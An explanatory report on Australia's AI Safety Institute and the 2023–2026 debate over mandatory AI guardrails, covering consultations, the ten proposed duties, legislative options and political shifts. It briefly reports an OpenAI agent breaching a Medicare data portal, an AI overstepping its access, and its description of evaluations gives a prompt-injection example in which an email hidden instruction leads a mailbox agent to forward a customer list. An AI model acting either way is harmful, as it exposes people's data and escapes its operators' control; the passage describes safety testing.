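# Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Debate over Mandatory AI Guardrails, 2023 to 2026

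## What the institute is and where it sits in Australian government

Australia's AI Safety Institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The federal government announced it on 25 November 2025. Its staff test advanced AI systems, monitor harm from AI in everyday use, and advise ministers, agencies and regulators on how to respond. The institute has no legal power to compel anyone, so it cannot demand a company's records, order a product off the market or fine a developer.

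The government announced the institute while setting aside a tougher policy, the mandatory guardrails it had proposed in September 2024. These would have placed ten legal duties on organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. On 2 December 2025, a week after announcing the institute, the government released the National AI Plan, which relied on existing law. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) reported that business had got what it wanted. The government returned to binding rules in July 2026, when the prime minister and two ministers announced a legal framework called the AI Standards, mainly for large data centres (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*). In November it extended the proposed framework to frontier AI companies and proposed a new regulator. By then it had learned that an AI agent from the US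 company OpenAI had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

### What an AI safety institute does

The companies that build the most capable AI models know far more about them than any government does. Governments set up AI safety institutes to try to narrow that gap by employing people who can examine the models directly, so that officials do not have to rely on the developers' accounts. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (the UK institute) in 2023. Lundie (2025), in *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, listed the UK institute's core functions as technical evaluation, foundational research and the exchange of information, and expected the Australian body to focus on much the same work.

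An evaluation is a structured test in which testers get access to a model, choose a danger to look for, and write tasks that stand in for it. They run the model on each task many times and score the results by criteria set beforehand. For example, a tester might evaluate an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal by itself, whose job is to read a shop's mailbox and reply to customers. The tester could hide in one email an instruction to forward the whole customer list to a stranger, then count the runs in which the agent forwards the list.

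The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists several joint exercises that Australian researchers have contributed to. Some examined agents and the risk of data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. Others checked how AI works across different languages, which matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. Australia takes part through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government bodies that work together on testing methods.

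Results like these are useful, but they show only how one version of a model behaved on the tasks that testers thought to write. A good score does not prove that the model is safe, so much of the research at such institutes is about how to measure safety better. The Australian institute also lists among its research topics how several agents behave when they act together and how risks change once people and organisations start to use a system.

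The institute's findings have practical effect mainly through advice. Within government, the institute is responsible for giving that advice. If a test exposes a new way to defraud bank customers, for example, it has to explain the problem to the agencies that supervise banks and pursue fraud, in terms they can act on. The National AI Centre, the industry department's body for AI adoption, turns the findings into practical advice for business and the public.

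### How an institute differs from a regulator

A regulator gets its legal powers from an Act of Parliament, which sets out duties and authorises a named body to enforce them, usually by demanding information, investigating, imposing penalties or going to court. A company that defies a regulator may break the law, but by refusing to work with the institute it loses at most some goodwill.

Suppose an online shop's chatbot keeps telling customers that they have no right to a refund on faulty goods. The institute could test the underlying model, try to work out why it gives the false answer, and check whether other products share the fault. It could pass its findings to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces consumer law and could require the shop to hand over information and take it to court. If the shop or the model's developer declined to talk to the institute,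 the institute would have to rely on what it could observe from outside. It works with frontier AI developers under memorandums of understanding, which record what both sides intend but are not normally legally binding.

The institute advises regulators and does not enforce the law, although ministers' early wording could be read otherwise. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) promised it the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". A week later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the National AI Plan that deals with risk, described the role more carefully. It said the institute would support existing regulators with advice, while they remained responsible for harms in their own fields. In a February 2026 briefing, officials told the assistant minister that the institute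 "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers (powers granted by an Act of Parliament). The briefing appears in the department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a collection of internal papers.

The November 2026 proposal would assign testing and enforcement to separate bodies. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, officials said the institute would independently assess models, while the new regulator would be able to penalise companies.

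### Ministers, departments and regulators

The institute is a branch of the Technology and Digital Policy Division in Australia's industry department. A department is the body of public servants that advises a minister and carries out the government's decisions. Departments split into divisions, and divisions into branches, each with a senior official in charge of a few teams. A minister is a member of parliament who takes political responsibility for an area of government. Senator Tim Ayres, Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, announced the institute and said that day that it would "operate from my department" (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). Andrew Charlton works alongside him as Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy.

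The institute's staff are ordinary public servants, subject to the usual rules on security and conflicts of interest, and they answer to the department's senior officials and through them to ministers. The institute is an administrative unit with no Act of its own, so a government could enlarge it, merge it with another branch or close it without asking parliament to repeal anything. The National AI Plan describes the institute's advice to regulators as independent, which fits its relationship with AI companies but is harder to defend in relation to the minister, since its staff ultimately answer to ministers.

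Unlike the institute, an independent statutory regulator is created by an Act, which sets its functions and usually limits how far a minister may direct its decisions. Examples include the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission and the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the law on online safety. A regulator's powers come from legislation rather than from its distance from a department. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which oversees medical software that uses AI, is part of the federal health department but can still act against a manufacturer under therapeutic goods legislation. The industry department could in principle house a regulator too. The institute cannot compel companies because parliament has given it no law to enforce.

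A branch receives its funding through its department. The Treasurer normally presents the federal budget in May, and the Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook usually follows in December with revised forecasts and any spending ministers have agreed to since. When Ayres announced the institute, journalists asked about its budget, and he left the figure for the mid-year update, which provided $29.8 million over four years.

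Some of the most detailed evidence about the institute is public only because of the Freedom of Information Act 1982, which lets anyone request documents from a federal agency. The agency can withhold passages on several grounds, including Cabinet secrecy, national security and the protection of officials' advice before a decision is made, and it generally publishes what it releases in a disclosure log. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the February 2026 briefing under the Act, it left the description of the institute's objectives and structure largely intact but blacked out the account of progress towards making the institute operational. The papers are therefore better evidence of officials' plans than of how quickly they carried them out.

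### The vocabulary of the debate

In Australian AI policy, a guardrail is a practice or duty that aims to keep an AI system from doing harm, such as telling job applicants that software has ranked their applications. Guardrails can be voluntary or mandatory, and in September 2024 the government published a document on each kind. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard was guidance that businesses were free to ignore. The other document was a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails, on which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) invited comments until 4 October. A mandatory guardrail would have made the notice to job applicants a legal obligation.

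The mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024 were for high-risk AI, which the proposal defined broadly. The category included AI whose use could seriously harm people's rights, safety or interests. Software that helps a hospital decide which patients a doctor sees first would probably qualify. The category also included general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for many tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot that can both draft a complaint to a landlord and explain fractions homework. Nobody can list every use of such a model in advance, so its risk is hard to judge from its intended use alone.

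Frontier AI is a narrower category. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government describes it as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". The newest and strongest model that a leading developer sells to chatbot subscribers would probably qualify, while a small model that sorts photographs on a phone would not. Because the description depends on current technology, a model that meets it one year may no longer meet it two years later. Ministers gave no threshold when they announced the rules in November 2026, so companies could not yet be certain which of them the rules would cover. The 2024 proposal could have covered a modest recruitment tool because of its use, whereas the 2026 proposal depends on the model's capability and the company behind it.

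The government argued that it could manage without a special AI law because technology-neutral laws already apply to what a person or company does, whatever tool they use. A car dealer who misleads a buyer about a vehicle's history breaks consumer law whether the false claim comes from a salesman, a brochure or a chatbot. Privacy, workplace and anti-discrimination laws work in a similar way. The government's National AI Plan cited a review by the Treasury, the economics ministry, which found that Australians have the same strong consumer protections for AI products as for traditional ones.

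If that finding holds across the other fields of law, regulators mainly lack knowledge, and an advisory institute can supply some of it. On the day of the announcement, Charlton also argued that any rules written then would be out of date within six or twelve months, while the institute would keep learning. That argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against broad duties, since a duty to test a system before release need not name any particular model or test. Technology-neutral law also has the weakness that it often applies after someone has suffered harm and can show who caused it, whereas a duty to test is meant to work before that point.

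### Australia before 2023

Australia entered 2023 with a set of voluntary principles and no statute specific to AI. The government had published Australia's AI Ethics Principles in November 2019. There were eight of them:

- human, societal and environmental wellbeing
- human-centred values
- fairness
- privacy protection and security
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- contestability
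- accountability

Contestability, the least familiar of these principles, means that people should have a timely way to challenge an AI system that significantly affects them. For example, a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software should be able to dispute the result. A bank that ignored the principle faced no penalty for doing so, although it might still have breached privacy or discrimination law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's plan for AI* presents the principles and the Voluntary AI Safety Standard as forerunners of the National AI Centre's current advice to business.

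Beyond the principles, Australia relied on general law and sector-specific measures. Albanese later described this approach as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", as quoted in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. In June 2023 the government used a discussion paper to ask the public whether the existing approach was enough. According to Manufacturers' Monthly's 2024 article *The Federal Government announces measures to make AI safer*, the government took the replies to mean that Australians wanted stronger regulation.

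| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Government publishes a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI |
| January 2024 | Government undertakes to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses |
| May 2024 | Australia signs the Seoul Declaration and commits to an AI safety institute |
| September 2024 | Government proposes ten mandatory guardrails and issues the Voluntary AI Safety Standard |
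| 25 November 2025 | Ministers announce the institute |
| 2 December 2025 | Government releases the National AI Plan and puts the mandatory guardrails on hold |
| 30 April 2026 | Industry department's target date for in-house testing of frontier AI |
| 15 July 2026 | Government announces the AI Standards, mainly for data centres |
| September 2026 | Government learns of the OpenAI agent's June breach of a Medicare portal |
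| 10 November 2026 | Government proposes a regulator for frontier AI safety |

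## The consultations of 2023 and 2024 and the ten proposed guardrails

The mandatory guardrails came out of two rounds of public consultation. In 2023 the industry department asked whether Australia needed new rules for AI. In September 2024 it published draft duties and asked how to turn them into law.

### The 2023 discussion paper

The department opened the first round on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. It wanted to find gaps in existing law and policy and to hear what else might support the development and use of AI. According to Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023), a law firm's summary, the department asked 20 questions and set a deadline of 26 July. The consultation eventually ran until 4 August.

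The department also drafted a scheme for sorting AI by risk. Corrs, another law firm, reported that the scheme followed the European Union's model and had three tiers. Low-risk AI had limited, reversible or brief effects, medium-risk AI had ongoing effects that were hard to reverse, and high-risk AI had systemic, irreversible or perpetual effects. The department's examples of high-risk AI were robot surgery and self-driving cars. A tool that wrongly rejects one job applicant is hard to place on this scale, because the harm may be serious for the applicant without being systemic or permanent. The 2024 proposal replaced the tiers with principles that focused more on the person affected.

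The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. Another 345 people attended virtual town halls and more than 200 joined roundtables.

The Australian Government summarised the replies in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published on 17 January 2024. Almost all respondents wanted the government to act against the harms of AI. Respondents broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough where a system could cause harm, and that low-risk uses, such as software that screens parcels, should not face heavy regulation.

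Respondents disagreed about what form the law should take. Industry groups preferred guidance from regulators or amendments to existing laws. Consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws, or a dedicated AI Act like those that the EU, Canada and Korea were pursuing. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) also noted that views differed among the many AI industry participants who replied.

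Civil society groups pressed for firm rules. *Submission* (Floreani, 2023), from the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, put human rights at the top of a summary of the group's position. Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* advised the government to avoid both voluntary and co-regulatory models. Under co-regulation, an industry typically drafts its own rules and a regulator approves them. Australia already uses co-regulation for online safety, where industry bodies write codes and the eSafety Commissioner registers those that meet the legal requirements.

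Respondents named at least ten areas of existing legislation that might need updating or clarifying. For example, they were unsure whether someone who makes a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording of a person) could be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct. Some also doubted that anyone could reliably sort AI by risk, arguing that nobody can predict every risk of a general-purpose model and that companies left to assess themselves would underestimate the danger. The government recorded these objections, but its 2024 proposal still relied on organisations to judge for themselves whether a use was high-risk.

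### The interim response and the expert group

The government concluded from the replies that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm from AI. It added that the speed and scale of AI could make some harm irreversible, so AI might need rules of its own. It also saw a need to consider specific obligations for frontier and general-purpose models, since Australian businesses build products on models developed overseas.

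The Australian Government committed only to "consider and consult on the case for and the form of new mandatory guardrails". In one passage it wrote that it would consider what mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another that it would consider whether they were appropriate. Some readers took this as a firmer promise. Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* told the law firm's clients that the government would seek to regulate AI and had left open only how it would do so.

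The government took three smaller steps immediately. It asked the National AI Centre to write a voluntary safety standard with industry, began work on labels for AI-generated material, and set up a temporary expert group to advise on the guardrails.

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, appointed twelve people to the AI expert group. He asked them for advice on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for guardrails in high-risk settings (Husic, 2024, *New artificial intelligence expert group*). The members included Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency CSIRO, and Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the University of Sydney. The group first met on 2 February 2024, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave it until 30 June.

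Lawyers Weekly's *Barrister, boutique firm owner, legal academics named in new AI expert group* (2024) reported that Paul Fletcher, the opposition's shadow minister for the digital economy, called the announcement a missed opportunity to make Australia a world leader in AI. Many respondents in 2023 had asked for a lasting advisory body, but the government said only that it might consider one later. The expert group's term therefore ended about two months before the public saw the proposals it had helped to shape.

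### The case for acting before harm occurs

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the proposals on 5 September 2024 in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The department wanted ex ante rules, which apply before a product reaches the people it might hurt. Australia already has such rules for some products, including medicines and medical devices.

The department gave several reasons why existing law might fail someone harmed by AI. Many laws place duties on the business that uses a model but not on the company that built it. Many also assume that a human made the decision. The person harmed may not know that AI was involved, or may have no way to find out how its developer trained it. Without that information, she will struggle to prove a breach of existing law.

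The department collected cases of harm to show that the danger was real. Amazon had scrapped a hiring program that favoured men. In 2019 tests for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found a face recognition system that falsely matched African American faces up to 100 times more often than Caucasian ones. In Australia, sellers had reportedly used AI to make fake First Nations art. Many of the cases came from overseas, so they are better evidence of what AI can do than of how often it harms Australians.

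The department proposed that the guardrails add to existing privacy, consumer, workplace and other laws, which AI companies would still have to obey.

### Which uses would count as high-risk

The guardrails would apply to two groups of AI: systems with a high-risk use that someone could foresee, and general-purpose models. For the uses, the department proposed that organisations weigh six matters:

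- harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations
- harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar weight
- harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law
- how severe and widespread any of these harms would be

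The last item was meant to keep the others in proportion. Almost any software could inconvenience somebody, so an organisation would also consider how many people a fault might hurt, how severe and how likely the harm would be, and whether it had already reduced the danger.

The item on human rights was harder to apply in Australia than in the EU or Canada because Australia has no single federal charter of rights, and its federal human rights laws deal mostly with discrimination based on age, disability, race or sex. The department therefore added the rights in treaties that Australia has joined, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so businesses would have had to judge their software partly against treaties that few of them read.

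The department gave some workplace examples. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it affects access to work and could discriminate. Software that draws up rosters might be too, for example if it ignored an employee's duty to care for a child. A tool that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. The risk of face recognition also depended on context. It is harmless enough when it unlocks the owner's phone, but may be high-risk when its results decide whether someone can get a government service.

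The main alternative was to follow the EU and Canada, which had both listed particular uses, such as recruitment, law enforcement and decisions about essential services. A company can check a list quickly, but a list may cover harmless uses and miss new ones. Principles adapt better, but they leave more room for honest disagreement and for companies to reach the conclusions that suit them. The department asked the public to choose between the two. It also asked which uses Australia should ban outright, and proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

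### General-purpose models

The department defined general-purpose models by what they can do rather than by their intended use, and took most of the wording from Canada's draft AI law.

The department was inconsistent about which models this category should cover. In one part of the paper it wrote that the category related "only to advanced, highly-capable" general-purpose models, but it later proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The difference is large, since a small open model that runs on a laptop may well serve a variety of purposes without being advanced.

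It also asked how to identify riskier models, and mentioned computing power as one possible criterion, with thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS. The EU's threshold of 10^25 counts the total arithmetic operations used to train a model. But the department's glossary defined FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of computer speed, so readers who relied on it would have misunderstood the test.

The department wanted to follow other countries partly to keep compliance costs down. Companies overseas build most of the highly capable models, and it hoped that similar rules would spare them from complying twice. The EU placed basic duties on all general-purpose models and extra duties on those that pose what it calls systemic risk, while Canada's draft law applied one set of duties to all general-purpose models.

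### The ten guardrails

The department grouped the guardrails under testing, transparency and accountability. In summary, they would have required organisations to do the following:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process. It would state who is responsible for the AI system, how the organisation trains its staff and how it means to comply with the law. The organisation as a whole would remain answerable, whatever roles it gave to individuals.
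2. Manage risk. The organisation would look for possible harm to people, groups and society before anyone used the system, reduce that harm and keep watching for new dangers. If a risk was severe enough, it might have to reconsider the use altogether. The department also wanted organisations to think about including workers when they assess AI for the workplace.
3. Protect the system and govern its data. Training data would have to be lawful, representative and fit for the purpose, and the organisation would disclose its sources. It would also need measures against hackers.
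4. Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. Tests would use objective, measurable criteria. Developers of general-purpose models would also have to do adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose.
5. Keep meaningful human oversight. A qualified person would have to understand the system well enough to step in. Where nobody could realistically supervise it in real time, a person should be able to review its output and reverse a decision.
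6. Inform people. Organisations would tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system. They would also use their best efforts to make AI-generated content detectable, for example with a watermark, a hidden marker that software can find.
7. Let people challenge the outcome. The organisation would need an internal complaints process, someone with responsibility for it, and enough information for the complainant to argue her case.
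8. Share information along the supply chain. Developers would explain a system's data, abilities and limits to the businesses that use it, with some protection for trade secrets. Those businesses would report failures back.
9. Keep records and give them to the authorities on request. In addition, anyone training a very large general-purpose model with potentially dangerous abilities would have to tell the Australian government about it.
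10. Carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the organisation has met the other guardrails. It would take place before release, again at intervals, and after any major change. The organisation would then receive a certificate that it could show to the public.

Most of these are duties to follow a process. The department did not say how accurate a system must be, or how differently a recruitment tool may treat men and women before its maker has to fix it. It expected technical standards to set some of these limits. Leaving them out made the guardrails flexible enough to cover both a hospital and a bank, but a company could carefully follow every step and still sell a biased product.

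The department would have allowed the developer, an outside firm or a government body to carry out the conformity assessment, and accepted that Australia might not have enough qualified assessors at first. Certification by developers would have relied on the kind of self-assessment that some respondents had distrusted in 2023.

The duty to report large training runs also raised a problem of jurisdiction, because foreign companies carry out nearly all of them. The department did not explain in detail how Australia would make a laboratory in California report to the Australian government.

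### Developers and deployers

The department divided the duties between developers and deployers. Developers design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications. Deployers supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. One organisation can be both, for example a bank that builds its own fraud detector. End users, such as the bank's customers, would have no duties under the guardrails.

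Each duty was to fall on whoever was best able to control the risk. A deployer usually cannot inspect the data behind a model it has bought, so the developer would be responsible for that data. The deployer knows who will use the system and for what, so it would be responsible for the risks of that use. Control also depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer keeps control if customers use it over the internet, but customers who download an open model can change it themselves.

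The boundary between developer and deployer remained unsettled. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties. The department asked how much a deployer in Australia should be able to change a system before taking on those duties.

### A CV-screening tool under the guardrails

Suppose a software company trains a tool that scores CVs and rejects those below a certain mark, then sells it to a supermarket chain. The tool decides who is suitable for a job, so it would be high-risk on the department's own reasoning. The company is the developer and the chain is the deployer. Their duties would have looked roughly like this:

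| Guardrail | Software company | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publishes who answers for the tool and how it will comply | Publishes who oversees the tool in recruitment |
| 2. Risk management | Looks for unfairness built into the tool, such as low scores for career breaks | Follows the instructions and looks for risks in its own hiring |
| 3. Data | Records where the training CVs came from and checks their quality | Checks and protects any CVs of its own that it adds |
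| 4. Testing | Compares results for different groups before sale | Watches the shortlists for new problems |
| 5. Human oversight | Designs the tool so that a recruiter can understand and overrule it | Trains recruiters to question the scores |
| 6. Informing people | Builds in labels if the tool also writes text, such as rejection emails | Tells applicants that AI helps decide who gets an interview |
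| 7. Challenge | No separate duty | Runs a complaints process for rejected applicants |
| 8. Supply chain | Explains the tool's data, limits and risks to the chain | Reports failures to the company |
| 9. Records | Keeps technical records of design, data and tests | Keeps records of how it used the tool |
| 10. Conformity | Completes an assessment before the chain starts using the tool | May need a new assessment if it retrains the tool |

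If the training CVs came mostly from men and the tool marked women down, the data and testing guardrails would give the company a good chance of noticing before selling it. If the company missed the problem, an applicant would at least know that AI had played a part, and she could ask the supermarket chain to review the decision. The company's records would help a regulator find the cause.

The guardrails would do less to compensate her, and she would still depend mainly on existing law, such as sex discrimination law. The notice and the records should make her case easier to prove. Her case would be more complicated if the chain had retrained the tool on its own past hires. The chain might then count as a developer, and it could disagree with the software company about whose data had caused the bias.

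### Three ways to turn the guardrails into law

The guardrails needed legislation, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out three options for it. The options differed mainly in how much existing law they would leave in place.

The most modest option was to amend existing laws one by one. Each agency would review the laws in its field, add any missing guardrails and leave enforcement to the existing regulator. Britain's Sunak government had taken a similar approach. Businesses and regulators already knew these laws, a company in a single sector would avoid a second set of rules, and the government could learn as it went. But the department thought this option was likely to make existing gaps and inconsistencies worse. Agencies might define high-risk AI differently, and some might never make the changes for lack of money or expertise. Duties that applied before an AI system's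 release would be possible only in fields where the law already allowed for them.

That last limit could be decisive for the CV tool. If the government amended privacy or workplace law to require employers to inform applicants, the supermarket chain would have to comply. But the software company could still escape the duties to test the tool and assess it before sale, because laws about employers do not necessarily cover their suppliers. If the company also sold a tool that ranks hospital patients, it might face a different definition of high-risk AI under health law.

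A framework law would have addressed the inconsistency. Parliament would pass one Act that defined high-risk AI and set out the guardrails, but its provisions would have no force until other laws referred to them. Existing regulators would then enforce the guardrails with their existing penalties. The Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014 already works this way, containing standard investigation and enforcement powers that other Acts can adopt. Common definitions would make compliance easier for companies operating in several sectors and leave fewer loopholes between laws. But the guardrails could reach no further than the laws that adopted them, and several agencies would have to change their legislation at about the same time.

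The CV tool and the hospital tool would then come under the same definition of high-risk AI. The applicant could benefit only if parliament amended workplace or discrimination law to bring the guardrails into force. Even then, the amended law might not cover the software company if it still applied only to employers.

The most ambitious option was a single AI Act for the whole economy. It would impose duties directly on developers and deployers, and an independent AI regulator would enforce them where no existing regulator did. The regulator could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The department modelled the option on Canada's draft law, which exempted areas where other laws already gave similar protection. In Australia, medical devices were a likely exemption. The department expected the Act to close gaps, apply rules to developers before they released their systems and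 build expertise in one place. It also warned of overlapping duties, confusion between regulators and the time and money needed to establish a regulator.

Here the software company would have to test the CV tool and complete its assessment before the supermarket chain could use it. If the company refused, a regulator could act against it without first showing that the tool had harmed an applicant. The chain would also have duties under the same Act.

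The department did not state a preference among the options or put a dollar figure on any of them, but its analysis favoured the AI Act. It listed three drawbacks of the Act and suggested that good drafting could reduce two of them. That was optimistic, because deciding when many older Acts should prevail over a new one is among the hardest parts of drafting it. The department's argument about developers was stronger, because the other two options could regulate developers only through laws that mostly do not apply to them.

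### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

The government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day as the proposals paper. The standard took effect immediately because it was guidance and needed no legislation. Husic (2024), in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, said it gave businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails". A business could reasonably have concluded that the binding version was coming, even though the department was still describing it as a proposal.

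Corrs' *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation* noted that the mandatory proposal closely matched the voluntary standard. Both contain ten guardrails, and the first nine cover the same topics, from accountability to record keeping. The tenth mandatory guardrail would have required a conformity assessment, whereas the tenth voluntary one asks organisations to engage with their stakeholders and consider their needs, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

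The supermarket chain could therefore have used the standard to prepare in case the guardrails became binding, by appointing someone to oversee the CV tool, telling applicants about it and keeping records. Under the standard's tenth guardrail, it would have talked to recruiters and applicants about how the tool affected them, but it would not have had to prove its compliance to anyone. The department thought such conversations were important under the mandatory scheme too, but included them in the general explanation rather than making them a separate duty.

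### The 2024 submissions

The public had four weeks, until 4 October 2024, to comment on a paper of more than 60 pages with 16 sets of questions. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. The government may have received more, since some people in such consultations ask the department to keep their replies confidential.

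Some industry bodies accepted the idea of regulation and concentrated on its design. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported "clear, risk-based regulations" but asked for a framework flexible enough to let the technology industry innovate and grow. These aims can conflict, because flexible rules leave companies to work out whether they have done enough. *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), from AusPayNet, the payments industry's self-regulatory body, broadly supported the framework, particularly its use of principles, which AusPayNet thought could balance consistency with the different needs of each industry.

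The Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, was more concerned about definitions. Its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* made no specific recommendations but asked for clarity on several points, starting with the meaning of high-risk and general-purpose AI. It quoted a sentence in which the department had described general-purpose models as AI systems, although elsewhere in the proposal paper the department used "model" for the engine and "system" for the product built around it.

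Such details affect who has to comply. If every general-purpose model counted as high-risk, a bank that used one only to summarise long documents could have had a deployer's duties, even though few people would call that use dangerous.

Lawyers and academics were broadly receptive. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called the proposals paper "thoughtfully prepared". The council understood the paper's aim to be reducing potential harm without unduly limiting innovation. The ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) quoted Weatherall, who was pleased that the government had recognised the need to use AI responsibly. She had helped shape the proposals as a member of the expert group, so her approval is weaker evidence of academic opinion than an outsider's would be.

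These few submissions, out of at least 275, cannot show the overall balance of opinion, but they do show that some organisations supported regulation in principle but attached conditions to it. When the consultation closed, the government had not yet chosen among its three options or settled which general-purpose models the guardrails would cover.

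## How the mandatory guardrails were set aside, 2024 to 2025

The consultation on the mandatory guardrails closed on 4 October 2024. On 2 December 2025 the government released a National AI Plan that relied on existing law instead. The guardrails were only ever a proposal, so ministers had no bill to withdraw and no vote in parliament to explain. Official papers and public statements record most of the steps ministers took between those dates, but much less of their reasoning.

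### The Senate committee recommends an AI Act

A second inquiry was already under way when the consultation closed. On 26 March 2024 the Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, had set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. A select committee is a temporary group of senators, usually from several parties, who investigate one subject and report on it. The government can ignore their recommendations.

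The committee's interim report in October 2024 dealt largely with elections, and one of its recommendations was that the guardrails also apply to AI in electoral and political settings. The *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) followed in November with 13 recommendations, the first of which was for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses of AI. The committee had chosen the most ambitious of the industry department's three options, a single AI Act. Sookman observed in *AI regulation in Australia opportunities and challenges* (2024) that Canada was struggling with the same choice.

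The department had asked the public whether to define high-risk AI by principles or by a list of uses. The committee wanted principles, supplemented by a non-exhaustive list. It also asked for a definition that clearly covered AI affecting people's rights at work, which would have left little doubt that a CV-screening tool was high-risk.

The committee was less careful with general-purpose models. It wanted the list of high-risk uses to include them explicitly, and gave large language models (the kind behind chatbots) as an example. But these models are a technology rather than a use, and the recommendation set no threshold for their size or ability. The department had wavered over whether to cover all such models or only advanced ones, and the committee chose to cover them all.

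Two senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, disagreed. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds called an AI Act a "last resort" for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They cited the Governance Institute of Australia, which had named the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and consumer law as laws that parliament could adapt. They expected an AI Act to hurt businesses at a time when productivity was barely growing, and they opposed treating all AI that affects rights at work as high-risk.

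McGrath and Reynolds also attacked the government for doing nothing, pointing out that ten months earlier it had found that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI. This was consistent with their other complaint, because the government could act by amending those laws. The senators left open the main question of which gaps amendments could not close.

Other committee members thought the report did not go far enough. The Australian Greens were disappointed that it did not recommend an overarching strategy to bring Australian regulation into line with Britain, Europe or California. Independent senator David Pocock wanted the government to "go further, faster", AAP reported in *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright pirates*.

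The guardrails were still official policy work at this point. Another parliamentary report, *Policy and regulatory environment*, drew on a November 2024 hearing and described them as the industry department's key AI project for the whole economy.

### From Husic to Ayres

Labor stayed in office after the May 2025 election, but Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry minister. After leaving the ministry, Husic argued for an AI Act. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, a campaign group's press release published by Journal of Cyber Policy, quoted his conclusion from two years of consultation that "we need an economy-wide approach". He reasoned that the technology would reach every part of the economy.

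The same release described a split among Labor MPs between Husic's position and Ayres's "lighter touch". In August 2025, InnovationAus' *Gap analysis shows existing laws 'inadequate' for AI age* reported that the government was looking for a "sensible, middle path" and might water down the proposed rules. By December, Ayres had decided to rely on existing law. The news report *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* stated that he presented the National AI Plan as a way to capture AI's economic opportunities, share the benefits and keep Australians safe. It identified the AI Act as the approach Husic had pushed.

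The change of minister probably made the guardrails easier to drop, because Ayres had not spent two years building the case for them. But Husic had not introduced a bill or publicly chosen one of the three options in the eight months between the proposals paper and the election. Under any industry minister, a law of this size would have needed the agreement of Cabinet, the group of senior ministers who decide the government's main policies.

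### The Productivity Commission's case for a pause

The Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent adviser on economic policy, made the most developed argument against going ahead with the mandatory guardrails. In its August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the commission wanted AI-specific regulation to be a last resort, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

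The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) summarised the draft recommendations. They amount to a procedure in three steps:

1. The government completes an analysis of the gaps that AI exposes in existing laws.
2. It considers AI-specific rules only where neither existing regulation nor a technology-neutral measure can deal with the harm.
3. Until it has done this work, it pauses its steps towards the mandatory guardrails.

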